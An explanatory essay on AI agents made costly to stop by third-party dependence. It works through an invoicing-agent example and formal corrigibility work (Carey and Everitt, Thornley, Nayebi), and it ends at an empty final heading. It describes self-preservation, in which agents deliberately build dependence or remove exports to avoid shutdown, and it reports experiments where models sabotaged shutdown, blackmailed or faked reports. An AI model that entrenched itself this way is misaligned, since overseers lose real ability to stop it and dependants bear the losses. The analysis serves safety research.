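# AI agents that become costly to stop because other people depend on them

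## What it means for an agent to be costly to stop

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that plans a task and carries it out with tools. It can send email, move money, write to a database or open an account with another service. It acts for the person or organisation that set it going, called its principal, and should follow the principal's instructions. Much AI safety research is about whether a principal can switch an agent off, and most of that work concerns agents that resist. An agent that can be switched off may still be costly to stop, because stopping it would hurt people who had no part in setting it up. An agent that runs for months can collect customers, contracts and roles inside other people's systems. The people who depend on it then stand to lose if it is stopped, and the agent, or whoever profits from it, can cite their losses as a reason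 to keep it running.

The difficulty is worst when the principal is gone. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), which covers agents that outlive their owners, describes three ways this happens: the principal dies, loses the cryptographic keys that control the agent, or belongs to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) whose members stop caring. A DAO is a group that holds money in common and votes on its use through software on a blockchain. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that a living owner may be hidden behind a decentralised network or a chain of anonymous companies, which leaves outsiders with nobody to contact. The most common case is probably an owner who loses interest and stops reading the alerts. In all of these cases the agent is unsupervised, meaning that it still runs although its principal is absent, gone or no longer paying attention.

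*Agent Inheritance Protocol* argues that no set of instructions covers every contingency, and that the principal fills the gaps by staying around to notice drift and correct it. The usual proposals for governing agents (identifiers, oversight duties, liability) all assume a principal who persists, watches and can be found. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a mechanical remedy for cases where there is no such principal. An agent's authority would depend on a credential that expires and a requirement to check in at intervals. If either lapsed, every system in the scheme would refuse to deal with the agent, which would end its activity. But people who relied on the agent would lose its service on a date nobody had told them about.

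### An agent that handles invoices for 40 shops

Suppose a freelance bookkeeper builds an agent that handles invoices for small shops. It drafts and sends each invoice, matches incoming payments and chases late payers. It charges every shop a monthly fee and uses the fees to pay its own hosting bill. Then the bookkeeper disappears, and nobody notices because the fees keep coming in and the server stays up. The agent now serves 40 shops.

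Each shop's account is a commitment, meaning anything an agent takes on that others rely on. Contracts, employees and roles in running infrastructure are also commitments. Each shop is a dependant, meaning a third party who would be worse off if the agent stopped. The bookkeeper's lost fees do not count toward how costly the agent is to stop, because the bookkeeper is the principal and not a third party. Anything the agent itself might be said to lose does not count either.

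Worse off than what? The comparison is with the agent carrying on as before. A shop might have gained a good deal from two years of cheap invoicing and still be a dependant, since what matters here is the drop from where it stands today. With that baseline fixed, the stop cost is the total loss to dependants if the agent stops at a given time with a given period of notice:

K(t, n) = Σᵢ kᵢ(t, n)

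Here t is the moment of the stop, n is the number of days' notice, and kᵢ is the loss to dependant i.

Take an abrupt stop, with no notice at all. The hosting company pulls the server on a Tuesday morning. Each shop loses its record of who owes what, rebuilds its books by hand, and never collects some of the money. Put the damage at $3,000 a shop:

K(t, 0) = 40 × $3,000 = $120,000

Now take an orderly stop: 30 days' notice, an export of each shop's data, and help in moving to a replacement. Thirty-six shops move, at a cost of $200 each in staff time. Four cannot move, and lose the full $3,000:

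K(t, 30) = (36 × $200) + (4 × $3,000) = $7,200 + $12,000 = $19,200

The difference is $100,800, so 84% of the cost of the abrupt stop came from the manner of stopping and was avoidable. A headline such as "shutting down this agent would cost small businesses $120,000" would be accurate only for the abrupt stop, and would badly mislead readers about the choice available.

Ten per cent of the shops bear more than 60% of the remaining $19,200. The total does not show this, so any serious estimate of stop cost should list the largest single losses next to the sum. It should also state what it leaves out. The $200 covers only the move itself. If the replacement costs more every month for years, that is a further loss, and the estimator has to decide openly whether to include it.

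The cost of a stop depends on when it happens as well as how much notice users get. When the agent had ten shops, an abrupt stop would have cost $30,000. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) describes a real stop that came early in a service's life. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, three days after one of them had been publicly released. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and global access returned on July 1. Few businesses can have built much on a model in three days. The same order a year later, carried out in the same way and with as little warning, would presumably have harmed users far more.

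K alone doesn't justify leaving an agent running, because it leaves out the harm the agent does while it runs. If the invoice agent is also misdirecting payments, 30 days' notice means 30 more days of misdirected payments. Notice saves the shops $100,800, or $3,360 a day over 30 days. If the agent does more damage than that each day, people should stop it at once, and someone will have to cover the shops' losses. Below that amount, notice is worth giving. Research on shutdown defines a formal condition called caution, which an agent meets if people can always shut it down without net harm. The invoice agent plainly fails it on most days.

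### Being able to stop an agent and being willing to

The hosting company could stop the invoice agent without its cooperation, and so could the bank that holds the agent's account. More generally, Perez separates the model from the program around it, arguing that text resisting shutdown does nothing until conventional software acts on it, and that someone can halt that software by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection.

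Perez treats stopping as an institutional practice that needs, besides the capacity to stop, someone with the authority to do it, evidence that justifies it, and a settled view of whose knowledge counts. Perez coded about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, retained 1,213, and found no stop in roughly 80% of cases. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, either the legal authority or the technical capacity was missing. For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly the legal authority.

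Someone can have both and still not act. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone may press. The man died ten days later. Perez uses the case to show that even the simplest stop depends on a bystander's willingness to act. Stopping the escalator would have caused almost no disruption. When people depend on an agent, stopping it disrupts what they are doing, which gives whoever could stop it a respectable reason to hold back.

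*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind the common reassurance that people can always switch a computer off: someone identifies the danger in time, it sits in components within reach, and interrupting them does not create an even greater hazard. Dependence undermines the third assumption. If finance, logistics, medicine or a power network relies on an AI process, an organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access but still find intervention hard because it has no workable alternative. The paper does not treat this as inevitable, since independent fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the work and rehearsed transitions all make interruption less disruptive. It also describes a slower version, in which people lose the knowledge and organisation they need to manage without the system, so they keep the formal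 right to withdraw a task from it but can no longer exercise that right in practice.

The paper's argument is conceptual. It lists six factors that affect the power to intervene: the ability to locate the process, observe it, isolate it and find someone with authority over it, along with dependence and fallback capacity. It doesn't measure any of them, but the distinction it draws fits the case of the 40 shops. A hosting company that discovered the agent would have no technical difficulty stopping it, but 40 customers of someone else's business would call on the day the server went down.

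The blog post *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* explains why such calls influence decision-makers. It was written after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and then took him back within days. The board had the power to dismiss him, but it gave way to pressure from people with a great deal to lose, including senior employees who were about to sell shares at a reported company valuation of $86 billion. The post predicts the same pattern with an AI system. The losses from a shutdown fall on specific people, such as customers and shareholders, while everyone shares the benefit of avoiding some unknown chance of some unknown disaster. Decision-makers therefore wait for one more piece of evidence.

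A reader replied that the post had things backwards. The reader argued that the board had support while people assumed it had a good reason, and lost it when no reason appeared, so switching off an AI would work if there were an actual reason. That is a fair criticism of the example, and a dismissed executive is a loose analogy for software. But it is a weaker objection to the underlying mechanism, because an unsupervised agent that serves its customers well gives nobody an obvious reason to stop it, and people usually suspect that something is wrong before they can prove it.

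### Dependence among six properties

*Can't we just unplug it?*, a May 2023 post by Oliver Sourbut, describes six properties that can make a system hard to switch off. Sourbut wrote it after officials at the British foreign ministry asked the question in its title. The post focuses on mechanics rather than motives, and it argues that a high degree of any one property can be enough.

| Property | Why it makes a stop hard | What Sourbut suggests |
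|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power or impact faster than anyone can react | Anticipate and build cautiously; quicker shutdown of servers helps a little |
| Imperceptibility | Nobody notices the growth in power, or the harmful ends, in time | Research that makes the system's workings visible; limits on high-impact uses of opaque systems |
| Robustness | There is no single point of failure, so a stop must find and reach every part | Unclear |
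| Dependence | Other things of value rest on the system and would suffer with it | Avoid relying on unproven systems; plan how to relieve the collateral harm |
| Defence | The system can deter or defeat an attempt to disable it, by weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection | No obvious technical remedy; better security and fewer weapons to seize |
| Expansionism | The system copies itself or grows, so it outpaces the effort to remove it | Protect or remove the resources it uses to grow |

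Dependence mainly affects whether people want to stop the system, while rapidity, imperceptibility, robustness and expansionism affect whether they can stop it in time. Sourbut explains dependence through systems and organisations that people call "too big to fail", which usually means that letting them fail would cause serious collateral damage. The prospect of that damage makes stopping the system less attractive. It also creates opponents, because some people would lose their livelihood, convenience or comfort, so the "we" in "we can just unplug it" includes people who will fight the unplugging.

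These properties can reinforce one another. Defence in Sourbut's sense includes legal and normative protection, and an agent with many dependants can cite their contracts in court and their hardship in public. Sourbut expected the earliest practical trouble to come from collateral damage, and thought emotional attachment to AI systems might matter as much as economic reliance. He also noted that developers competing for market share have their own reasons to make a system hard to do without.

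### Three things that resemble dependence

Shutdown resistance is the property easiest to confuse with being costly to stop. In experiments that Perez reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs. The invoice agent need not resist at all. It can halt within a second of the command, and the 40 shops that depend on it will start losing money a second later. Prompt obedience can even increase the harm. Perez recounts a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's. If 40 shops had relied on that agent, its readiness to stop would have caused their losses.

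Technical robustness depends on how many places a stop has to reach. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* describes a hypothetical engineer at OpenAI trying to turn off every running copy of GPT-4, then the company's leading model, across several products, dozens of systems and a second company, Microsoft, that ran its own copies. In a real case of an incomplete stop, Microsoft switched off its chatbot Tay 16 hours after releasing it in 2016, then accidentally switched it back on a week later. A technically robust system can still have a stop cost of zero, as with a computer virus that nobody needs. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that redundancy in the form of spare capacity keeps essential services going during a shutdown, while extra copies of the hazardous process make the shutdown harder. For example, a second, unrelated invoicing service with room for 40 customers lowers K,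 but a second copy of the agent on another server means the hosting company has two things to stop.

The closest existing concept is the switching cost, economists' term for the money, time and effort a customer spends to change suppliers. In the example, the switching cost is $200, and it is part of the stop cost whenever there is notice. But a shop that switches chooses when to do so, while the old service is still running and its data is still there. A shop caught by an abrupt stop has neither advantage, so it loses fifteen times as much. The switching cost can also be higher than the stop cost. A gym that charges $500 for early cancellation imposes a high switching cost on its members, but if the gym closes down, they just stop paying. A shop that switches alone can also choose from every bookkeeper in town, whereas 40 shops cut off on the same morning compete for the same few.

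### Three grades of dependence

Ordinary dependence is the dependence that comes with being useful. Even if the invoice agent had followed good practice, giving every shop a full export and maintaining a list of alternatives, each of the 40 shops would still have paid about $200 to move, or about $8,000 in total. No reasonable person would blame the agent or its owner for that. A good plumber who retires leaves customers in the same position.

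The $8,000 is the minimum cost in the example. The four stranded shops each lose $2,800 beyond the ordinary cost of moving, which adds $11,200. Stopping the agent without notice adds the remaining $100,800, and whoever stops it controls much of that amount. The $11,200 depends on why the four shops cannot move, and very different histories could produce the same figure.

The shops' trade may be so unusual that no other service will take them, in which case their dependence is also ordinary, though unlucky. Or the agent may have stored their records in its own format, under a single account, and never written an export because no task called for one. This is careless dependence, in which nobody meant to trap the shops or thought about how they would leave. It can build up through steps that each look sensible, such as a custom report for one shop and a special link to a wholesaler for another.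 Perez notes a similar pattern in realistic tests of agents, where the common failure is gradually drifting past a limit, and open resistance to shutdown is among the rarer ones.

In the remaining history, the agent removed a working export because it would be easier to stop if shops could leave easily. This deliberate dependence is a form of self-perpetuation, meaning conduct that keeps an agent running and is not explained by the needs of its principal or its dependants. In the experiments that Perez recounts, models resisted shutdown or replacement through sabotage, blackmail and faked reports. These results do not show that any agent has acquired customers to avoid being stopped, but they make it unwise to assume that none would.

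The stop cost is $19,200 with notice in all three histories. We therefore can't use K to tell the careless agent from the scheming one; that takes evidence about why the agent did what it did. The shops also suffer just as much when the cause is innocent. The grade affects who should pay, how much trust the agent deserves while it winds down, and whether its appeal to the shops' welfare merits a hearing, but not how strongly dependence protects the agent. In a short story attached to *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a company's board hesitates to shut down an agent that has been secretly acquiring servers, because thousands of business customers now rely on it. The product became indispensable by selling well, but the board's delay still gives the agent time to start hiding its activities.

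### Testing the definition

A driverless car has a very high stop cost while it is moving at motorway speed. If its software is shut off suddenly in the fast lane, the people inside may die, and so may whoever is driving behind. If the car has half a minute's notice and a hard shoulder to pull onto, stopping it does almost no harm, and no data has to be exported first. The European Union's AI Act addresses this sort of case by requiring that a stop procedure for high-risk systems bring them to a halt "in a safe state".

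The cost falls on the passengers and on other road users. An owner riding in the car is the principal, so the cost to the owner is not counted. The cost to a driver in the next lane is counted, even though that driver never chose to rely on anything. The definition therefore covers people who are merely exposed to a stop as well as people who signed up for a service. Physics creates most of the cost, but the agent chooses the speed within limits, and that choice changes K from minute to minute. Perez observes that no rule can shorten a train's braking distance, but that rules can set speeds and spacing so that the possible stop remains good enough. Capping the stop cost an agent may build up would apply the same idea to customers.

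An agent that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid looks like the extreme case, since a blackout harms everyone connected to the grid. The formula also fits this case poorly because the losses can't be added up separately. A hospital's loss, for example, depends on whether the telephone network, fuel deliveries and water supply have failed too. Perez's studies of older technologies describe two problems with stopping that also apply to a grid. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so operators shut down in a fixed sequence. On a railway, stopping one train causes others to stop, so a stop needs coordination across the whole network.

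Yet most of that danger comes from losing electricity, not from losing the agent. Households depended on the grid long before any AI system ran it. The agent's stop cost is the difference between running the grid with the agent and running it with the next best option available. If the utility keeps a staffed control room that can take over within minutes, the difference may be small. If it sent the operators home three years ago, the difference is very large, and the utility's managers created it. *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI*, a post, proposes that regulators require providers to keep a safer, weaker model ready to take over while the dangerous one is off, just as hospitals must have backup power. Such a rule would lower K without changing the agent. The dependence on the grid controller arose from human carelessness, unless the agent itself recommended closing the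 control room, in which case someone would need to find out why.

The popular free tool poses the opposite problem, because its stop cost is high but the harm to each user is trivial. Imagine an agent that tidies up scanned documents for two million people, who pay nothing and have no contract with it. Suppose that if it disappeared, each of them would spend a dollar's worth of time finding another. The stop cost is $2 million, more than sixteen times that of the invoice agent. A month's notice and a link to three competitors would remove most of it. The agent created this cost in the sense that people came to rely on it because it was good, which is ordinary dependence in its mildest form.

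Ranking agents by K alone would therefore make the document tool look like a much bigger problem than the invoice agent. That is the wrong order for deciding where to be careful, because the largest individual loss is $1 for the document tool and $3,000 for the invoice agent. But the ranking might be quite a good predictor of how hard each agent would be to stop, since two million mildly annoyed users can protest much more loudly than four shopkeepers who cannot send their invoices.

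## Why an agent that obeys the off switch can still avoid being stopped

Researchers who work on switching agents off usually aim for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction from the people in charge of it. Nate Soares and colleagues set out the idea in 2015, describing an agent that tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' ability to shut it down even as it builds new agents. None of these requirements concerns the damage a shutdown would do. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt modeled a single shutdown mathematically and had to add a condition about that damage before they could prove that the human is better off.

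### A shutdown in five steps

The model is a chain in which each step can affect the later ones:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is the agent's first decision, made before anyone asks it to stop. H is the human's request, and H = 0 means "shut down". D₂ is the agent's second decision, whether to comply. S is the shutdown outcome, and S = 0 means that the agent and any other agents it has created have really shut down. U is the human's utility, a number for how well things turn out by the human's own values.

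Carey and Everitt illustrate the chain with a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. At D₁ it can manipulate the user into staying. At D₂ it can either close when the user tells it to or open a new window and carry on.

Deciding to comply and actually stopping are separate steps in the model because either can happen without the other. An agent may comply at D₂ and still not be stopped, because at D₁ it handed its work to other agents that ignore the request. Or the human may shut the agent down directly, so that S = 0 whatever the agent decides. The model contains only one request, but it can represent one moment in a long run, with D₁ standing for every decision up to that moment, such as those an agent made over months of signing up customers.

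Carey and Everitt call an agent's policy beneficial if the human's expected utility under it is at least zero, a neutral level that the modeller picks.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Obedience means that the agent shuts down with certainty if someone asks it to:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The "do" means we imagine setting the request ourselves, whatever the human would have asked for. Obedience therefore describes what the agent would do if it received an order, so an agent can be perfectly obedient without ever receiving one.

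Vigilance is about the human. Write x for everything the human can observe, and U₀ for the utility the human would get if the agent shut down. The human is vigilant if:

E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x] implies H = 0

A human is vigilant if they ask the agent to stop whenever the evidence suggests that letting it proceed is worse than stopping it. Asking too often is allowed, so a human who always asks is vigilant. The agent must make sure that the human stays vigilant, which rules out hiding facts that would prompt a request to stop.

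Caution means that a shutdown does no net harm on average:

E[U₀] ≥ 0

Carey and Everitt call an agent that meets all three conditions "shutdown instructable", their version of corrigible. They require caution because an agent without it could obey every order, keep its overseer fully informed, and still avoid shutdown by "making itself indispensable to the human".

### An agent that nobody wants to stop

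Suppose an agent keeps the books for some small shops. Its owner watches it closely and cares about the shops. The owner then learns that the agent is leaking customers' details. The owner weighs all the good and harm the agent would go on to do, and values letting it continue at −20.

If no shop relies on the agent yet, stopping it is worth 0. That is better than the −20 from letting it continue, so the owner asks it to stop, and it complies. But suppose the agent has spent D₁ taking over the shops' records, so that stopping it is now worth −50.

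| | Before dependence | After dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Value of continuing | −20 | −20 |
| Value of stopping | 0 | −50 |
| The attentive owner | Asks for a stop | Doesn't ask |
| Outcome | 0 | −20 |

The agent has not disobeyed, because nobody ordered it to stop. If a tester gave that order, the agent would stop at once. The owner has done nothing wrong either, since vigilance requires a stop request only when continuing is worse than stopping. The outcome is still −20, when it could have been 0. The owner could order a stop anyway, but the outcome would then be −50. The decision at D₁ made both options bad before the owner had a choice to make.

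Similarly, if stopping an agent is worth −50, a sensible owner has no reason to stop it until it does more than 50 units of net harm. That threshold rises with every customer who depends on the agent.

Caution closes the loophole by ruling out the move at D₁. Once the shops depend on the agent, E[U₀] is −50, so the agent is no longer cautious, even if it never misbehaves. Partial caution also helps. If notice and a data export raised the value of stopping from −50 to −5, the owner would again ask the agent to stop, and the outcome would be −5 instead of −20. A practical limit on dependence can therefore be somewhat above zero and still provide most of the benefit.

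The loophole also weakens a common reason for focusing on shutdown resistance. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, argue that an agent that seeks power but doesn't resist shutdown would probably do limited damage, since people would shut it down as soon as they noticed what it was doing. In the example, the owner notices and has a working switch but leaves the agent running.

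Real owners may also lack the will to stop an AI, and Conitzer (2026) points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that they may have trouble judging when to do so. Both weaknesses make the problem worse, but the loophole would exist without either.

This happens only if the owner cares about the shops. U is the human's utility, so it includes the shops' losses only as far as the human minds them. An owner who didn't care would put the value of stopping at 0 and stop the agent. The agent would count as cautious under the formula, even though stopping it would harm 40 businesses. So dependence protects an agent from being stopped by owners who care about the shops, and by indifferent owners only when lawsuits or bad publicity make them pay attention. Adding the dependants' losses, which the stop cost measures, directly to the condition would fix this, but it would change Carey and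 Everitt's definition. Their proofs cover only a human whose utility already includes those losses.

### Why the guarantee needs caution

The main result is that any shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. The argument is short. Take each possible observation x in turn. If continuing is at least as good as stopping, then E[U | x] ≥ E[U₀ | x]. If continuing is worse, the vigilant human asks for a stop and the obedient agent stops, so E[U | x] = E[U₀ | x]. The human never does worse than shutdown in either case. Averaging over all observations gives:

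E[U] ≥ E[U₀] ≥ 0

Obedience and vigilance guarantee the first inequality, and caution guarantees the second. Without caution, the human can count only on doing no worse than under a shutdown, and there is no limit on how bad the agent may have made shutdown. In the example, the first inequality holds because −20 ≥ −50, even though both outcomes are bad for the human.

Caution is an average, so an agent can meet the requirement even if shutting it down would occasionally be disastrous. Suppose a shutdown leaves people at +1 in 99 cases out of 100 and at −90 in the remaining case. The average is 0.99 − 0.90 = +0.09, so the agent passes. Carey and Everitt anticipate this objection and reply that anyone who dislikes risk should build that dislike into U, which would push the −90 much lower. That answers the formal point, but it assumes that somebody has thought about the disastrous case.

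The verbal descriptions of caution are also stronger than the formula. Carey and Everitt write that people can "always" shut down a cautious agent without disutility, and Gunter and colleagues paraphrase this as saying that shutdown is never harmful. A condition closer to those words would require E[U₀ | x] ≥ 0 for every x the human might observe. The same proof would then show that the human can expect at least zero utility in every situation, so no overseer could conclude from the evidence that the agent had become too costly to stop. Shutdown could still lead to disasters that nobody could foresee.

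### What weaker guarantees leave open

Some researchers have suggested that the real point of corrigibility is non-obstruction, the idea that the human would still be in control after a change of mind. An agent is non-obstructive if, for each of a given set of changes in the human's values and behaviour, having the agent around is at least as good as shutting it down. Carey and Everitt prove that non-obstruction is equivalent to obedience plus vigilance, provided the changes don't make the human less vigilant.

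That theorem is strong, but it leaves the loophole open. Keeping the indispensable bookkeeping agent running is worth −20 and shutting it down is worth −50, so running it is better. Suppose the owner comes to care much more about privacy, and the value of keeping it running falls to −70. The owner now asks the agent to stop, and it obeys. The result is −50, the same as shutdown, so the agent still passes the test. It passes because the test compares it with a shutdown that the agent itself has made worse. It would fail a test that compared it with never having been switched on, which is worth 0, since both −20 and −50 are lower.

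The best-known methods for making agents accept shutdown leave them with no reason to prepare for it. Utility indifference gives the agent a compensating reward when someone tells it to shut down, set so that the agent gains nothing by seeking or avoiding the order. The agent then makes its first decision as though the order will never come. Carey and Everitt prove that this method can produce an agent that obeys every shutdown request it receives, but they assume that every policy available to the agent is already cautious. They need this assumption because an agent that plans as though it will never be stopped has no reason to write a data export in case it is.

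Causal indifference improves on this. The agent prepares both for receiving the shutdown order and for not receiving it, and ignores its own influence over which happens. It therefore avoids creating helpers that would refuse to stop. But in the version that Carey and Everitt analyse, the shutdown part of the objective only penalises the agent for still running after the order. It includes no penalty for harm to customers, so the agent prepares to stop promptly but has no reason to limit the harm that stopping causes. The guarantee again assumes that the best policies happen to be cautious.

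*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a more recent method for training obedient agents, which scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had rejected all updates. In navigation puzzles and coding tasks, agents trained this way accepted shutdown and changes of goal while still performing well. Such an agent should gain nothing from using its customers' dependence to avoid shutdown. If its goal is revenue, though, it will still acquire customers who depend on it.

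Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its job. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so a corrigible policy can have negative expected value and a beneficial one can be incorrigible. To show that the five objectives still produce a benefit, Nayebi assumes vigilance and caution, and says that caution holds "by design".

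In the multi-round version, the caution assumption concerns the value of being shut down from the starting state. An invoice agent easily meets this assumption because it has no customers on its first day, but it then signs up 40 shops. The same theorem's vigilance assumption also requires the agent's work to have non-negative expected value for as long as it behaves safely, which excludes the −20 case by assumption. The low-impact objective looks more promising. It penalises the agent for changing how achievable other goals are, using a set of goals chosen by the designer. If one of those goals were "the shops can keep their books without the agent", the objective would penalise each step that made the shops more dependent on the agent.

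### Building caution in

Since the earlier methods assume caution, Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that imposes it. Among all available policies, choose the one with the highest expected reward that also satisfies:

- the human is vigilant with probability 1
- P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1
- E[U₀] ≥ 0

If any policy meets the three constraints, the algorithm returns one that is shutdown instructable. Suppose the bookkeeping agent would get a reward of 10 for taking over the shops' records and 4 for leaving each shop a working copy. Without the constraints, it takes over the records. The caution constraint rules out that plan because E[U₀] would be −50, so the agent leaves each shop a working copy instead.

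Vigilance and caution are hard to apply because both refer to the human's true utility function, which nobody can write down. If somebody could, the developers might as well build an agent that maximises it directly, and they would have little need for a human to give orders. Carey and Everitt raise this problem and add that corrigibility was supposed to protect people precisely when the agent is wrong about their values. They suggest approximations that don't need the full function, such as rewarding actions whose effects are small or reversible.

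The objection seems less serious than it sounds for commercial dependence. Estimating what 40 shops would lose if their invoicing stopped takes an afternoon with a spreadsheet and some telephone calls, not a theory of human values. The estimate would be rough, and it would miss things people find hard to price, such as attachment to an AI companion. But it would still be good enough to identify an agent that is far over the line.

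Whether an agent is cautious also depends on how shutdown is defined. For Carey and Everitt, the ideal shutdown would end the agent's influence and hand control back responsibly. Very few useful agents are cautious if S = 0 means switching off the server immediately. Many more are if it means 30 days' notice and a handover, but a misbehaving agent would then be in charge of its own handover for those 30 days.

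### Where to put zero

A pacemaker controller seems to be a counterexample to the requirement that agents be safe to stop. Stopping it could kill the patient, yet nobody wants to ban pacemakers.

How bad it is to stop the pacemaker's controller depends on what zero utility represents. If zero is the patient's life today, with the pacemaker working, stopping the controller is a catastrophe. If zero is how the patient would have fared without a pacemaker, stopping the controller may only return them to that position. Carey and Everitt allow either choice, since adding a constant to a utility function can set zero at whatever level the modeller requires.

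But letting anyone move the zero point is dangerous. If zero is set at −50 on the original scale, the indispensable bookkeeping agent counts as cautious without any change in its behavior. It also counts as beneficial, because "beneficial" now means no worse than −50. For the definitions to be useful, zero has to be fixed before people come to depend on the agent, and the natural choice is the outcome they would have had if nobody had deployed it. The pacemaker controller can pass on that baseline, while the agent that turned a 0 into a −50 still fails.

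The choice also changes how we judge the agent with 40 shops. Suppose it has saved each shop $100 a month for two years, or $2,400 in total. An abrupt stop still costs every shop $3,000, but in an orderly stop only the four shops that cannot move lose that much.

| Zero is set at | Abrupt stop, all shops | Orderly stop, all shops |
|---|---|---|
| Each shop's position today | −$120,000 | −$19,200 |
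| Each shop's position had it never signed up | −$24,000 | +$76,800 |

The agent fails in three of the four cells. It passes only with a generous baseline and a well-run stop, and even then the total of +$76,800 hides four shops that end up $600 worse off than if they had never used the agent. The total also includes past savings, so an agent that has already helped people enough could become harder to leave and still pass until the added losses outweighed those savings.

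So the fixed baseline answers the pacemaker objection only in part. Doctors may have stopped offering an older treatment because the new controller worked so well. Stopping the controller could then leave its patients worse off than if nobody had introduced it, and a strict ban on negative numbers would forbid a service that saves lives. The sensible response is to allow some dependence, with a limit and a plan for the handover. For a pacemaker, a useful condition is that another controller can take over before the patient is harmed.

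### When nobody is left to ask

If an agent's owner disappears, the agent can keep running without ever disobeying a request to stop, because no request comes. It would still stop if someone asked, but the owner was the only person meant to be watching it.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that constant supervision is impractical in some settings and define an alternative, shutdown alignment, which asks the agent to stop when it ought to, whether or not anyone has told it to:

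E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x] implies P(S = 0 | x) = 1

Shutdown alignment uses the same comparison as vigilance, but makes the agent responsible for acting on it. Before any shop depends on the leaking bookkeeping agent, letting it run has a value of −20 and stopping it has a value of 0, so a shutdown-aligned agent must switch itself off. This improves on an obedient agent, which would wait for ever for its owner to return. Once the shops depend on it, stopping it has a value of −50, so shutdown alignment lets it run. The agent never has to stop as long as stopping would do people more harm than the agent will do by running, and it can ensure this remains true by taking on more dependants.

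An agent can also misjudge the comparison in favour of running. Suppose the harm is 20 every month instead of 20 in total. Stopping now is worth −50, while running for another month and then stopping is worth −70, so the agent should stop now. But an agent that weighs only the coming month's 20 against the 50 will put off stopping every month. After a year it will have done 240 units of harm, and stopping will still cause another 50. Carey and Everitt's definition avoids this mistake because it counts the agent's future conduct as well as its past, but a program that reviews its position once a month might still make it.

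Adding caution restores the guarantee, as Carey and Everitt prove by nearly the same steps as before that any policy that is both cautious and shutdown aligned is beneficial. When the principal is absent, caution matters more in practice than shutdown alignment, because anyone can check in advance whether an agent has a data export and a replacement ready, whereas shutdown alignment depends on the agent's own judgement at the time.

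That requires a lot of trust in the agent's judgement. One of Carey and Everitt's chatbots manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user says. It counts as shutdown aligned because it always stops when stopping is better. But if the user's values change so that the user only wants to be obeyed, the outcome is worth −1 to the user, whereas a shutdown would have been worth 0. If no principal is around, nobody can notice that an agent has misread what people want or overestimated how much they would miss it.

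It is also unclear whose utility U is. If the bookkeeper has died, the agent could use its best guess at what the bookkeeper cared about, which might not have included the shops. It could use the shops' interests instead, but then it would also have to count the interests of the people whose details it is leaking.

### Does building dependence break the older rules?

Soares and colleagues' requirements for a corrigible agent don't clearly forbid this behaviour. The agent must preserve its programmers' ability to shut it down, and an owner who faces a loss of 50 has arguably lost some of that ability in practice. But the owner still has it in the literal sense, because the switch works and the agent will respond to it. The ban on manipulation doesn't settle the question either, because taking on customers openly and serving them well doesn't deceive anyone.

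*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives a more precise version, in which the agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley's formal model includes an action called Prevent, which lowers the chance that somebody presses the button. In the bookkeeping example, building dependence lowers that chance from 1 to 0, so judged only by its effect, it is completely successful prevention.

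But the rule forbids trying to prevent a press of the button, and an agent that takes on customers because they pay isn't trying to do that. Thornley's first theorem shows that agents meeting certain conditions will try to prevent a press if they prefer the button unpressed. It doesn't directly apply here, because its setting covers only actions that change the chance of a press without changing what happens afterwards. An agent that lets customers come to depend on it leaves the button alone but makes the results of a press worse.

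Thornley's third theorem shows that an agent patient enough to be useful will sometimes give up part of its goal now to influence shutdown later. In one example, an agent that collects facts forgoes 50 of them at the first step to avoid shutdown and discover 101 at the next. An agent that served shops at a loss for a year to become hard to remove would be making the same sort of trade.

Training an agent not to manipulate people out of using its off switch would be difficult. Thornley lists several ways to stop people pressing a button without touching it, including misleading arguments, promises, threats and decoy buttons, and concludes that no simple formula seems to separate button manipulation from other behavior. Dependence is especially hard to train against because the agent can send a shop the same sign-up email whether its aim is to earn a fee, as its owner intended, or to protect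 itself from being shut down.

The older rules therefore catch deliberate dependence, if someone can prove the motive, but miss dependence that builds up through carelessness or good service. Carey and Everitt observe that corrigibility is partly about what an agent attempts, while their own conditions concern its behaviour and the consequences. This is why caution catches all three kinds of dependence, and why a tester can check for it without looking inside the agent. But caution, like the stop cost, doesn't depend on motive, so it puts the same limit on innocent and guilty agents.

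Caution also matters for agents that don't want to survive. Conitzer explores giving a powerful AI the goal of being shut down, while making shutdown hard enough to reach that the AI does useful work in the meantime. One risk Conitzer identifies is that people come to depend on the AI, "possibly even existentially", before it works out how to switch itself off. Such an agent has no interest in making itself indispensable, but people could still be badly hurt when it stops.

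### If agents rarely resist shutdown

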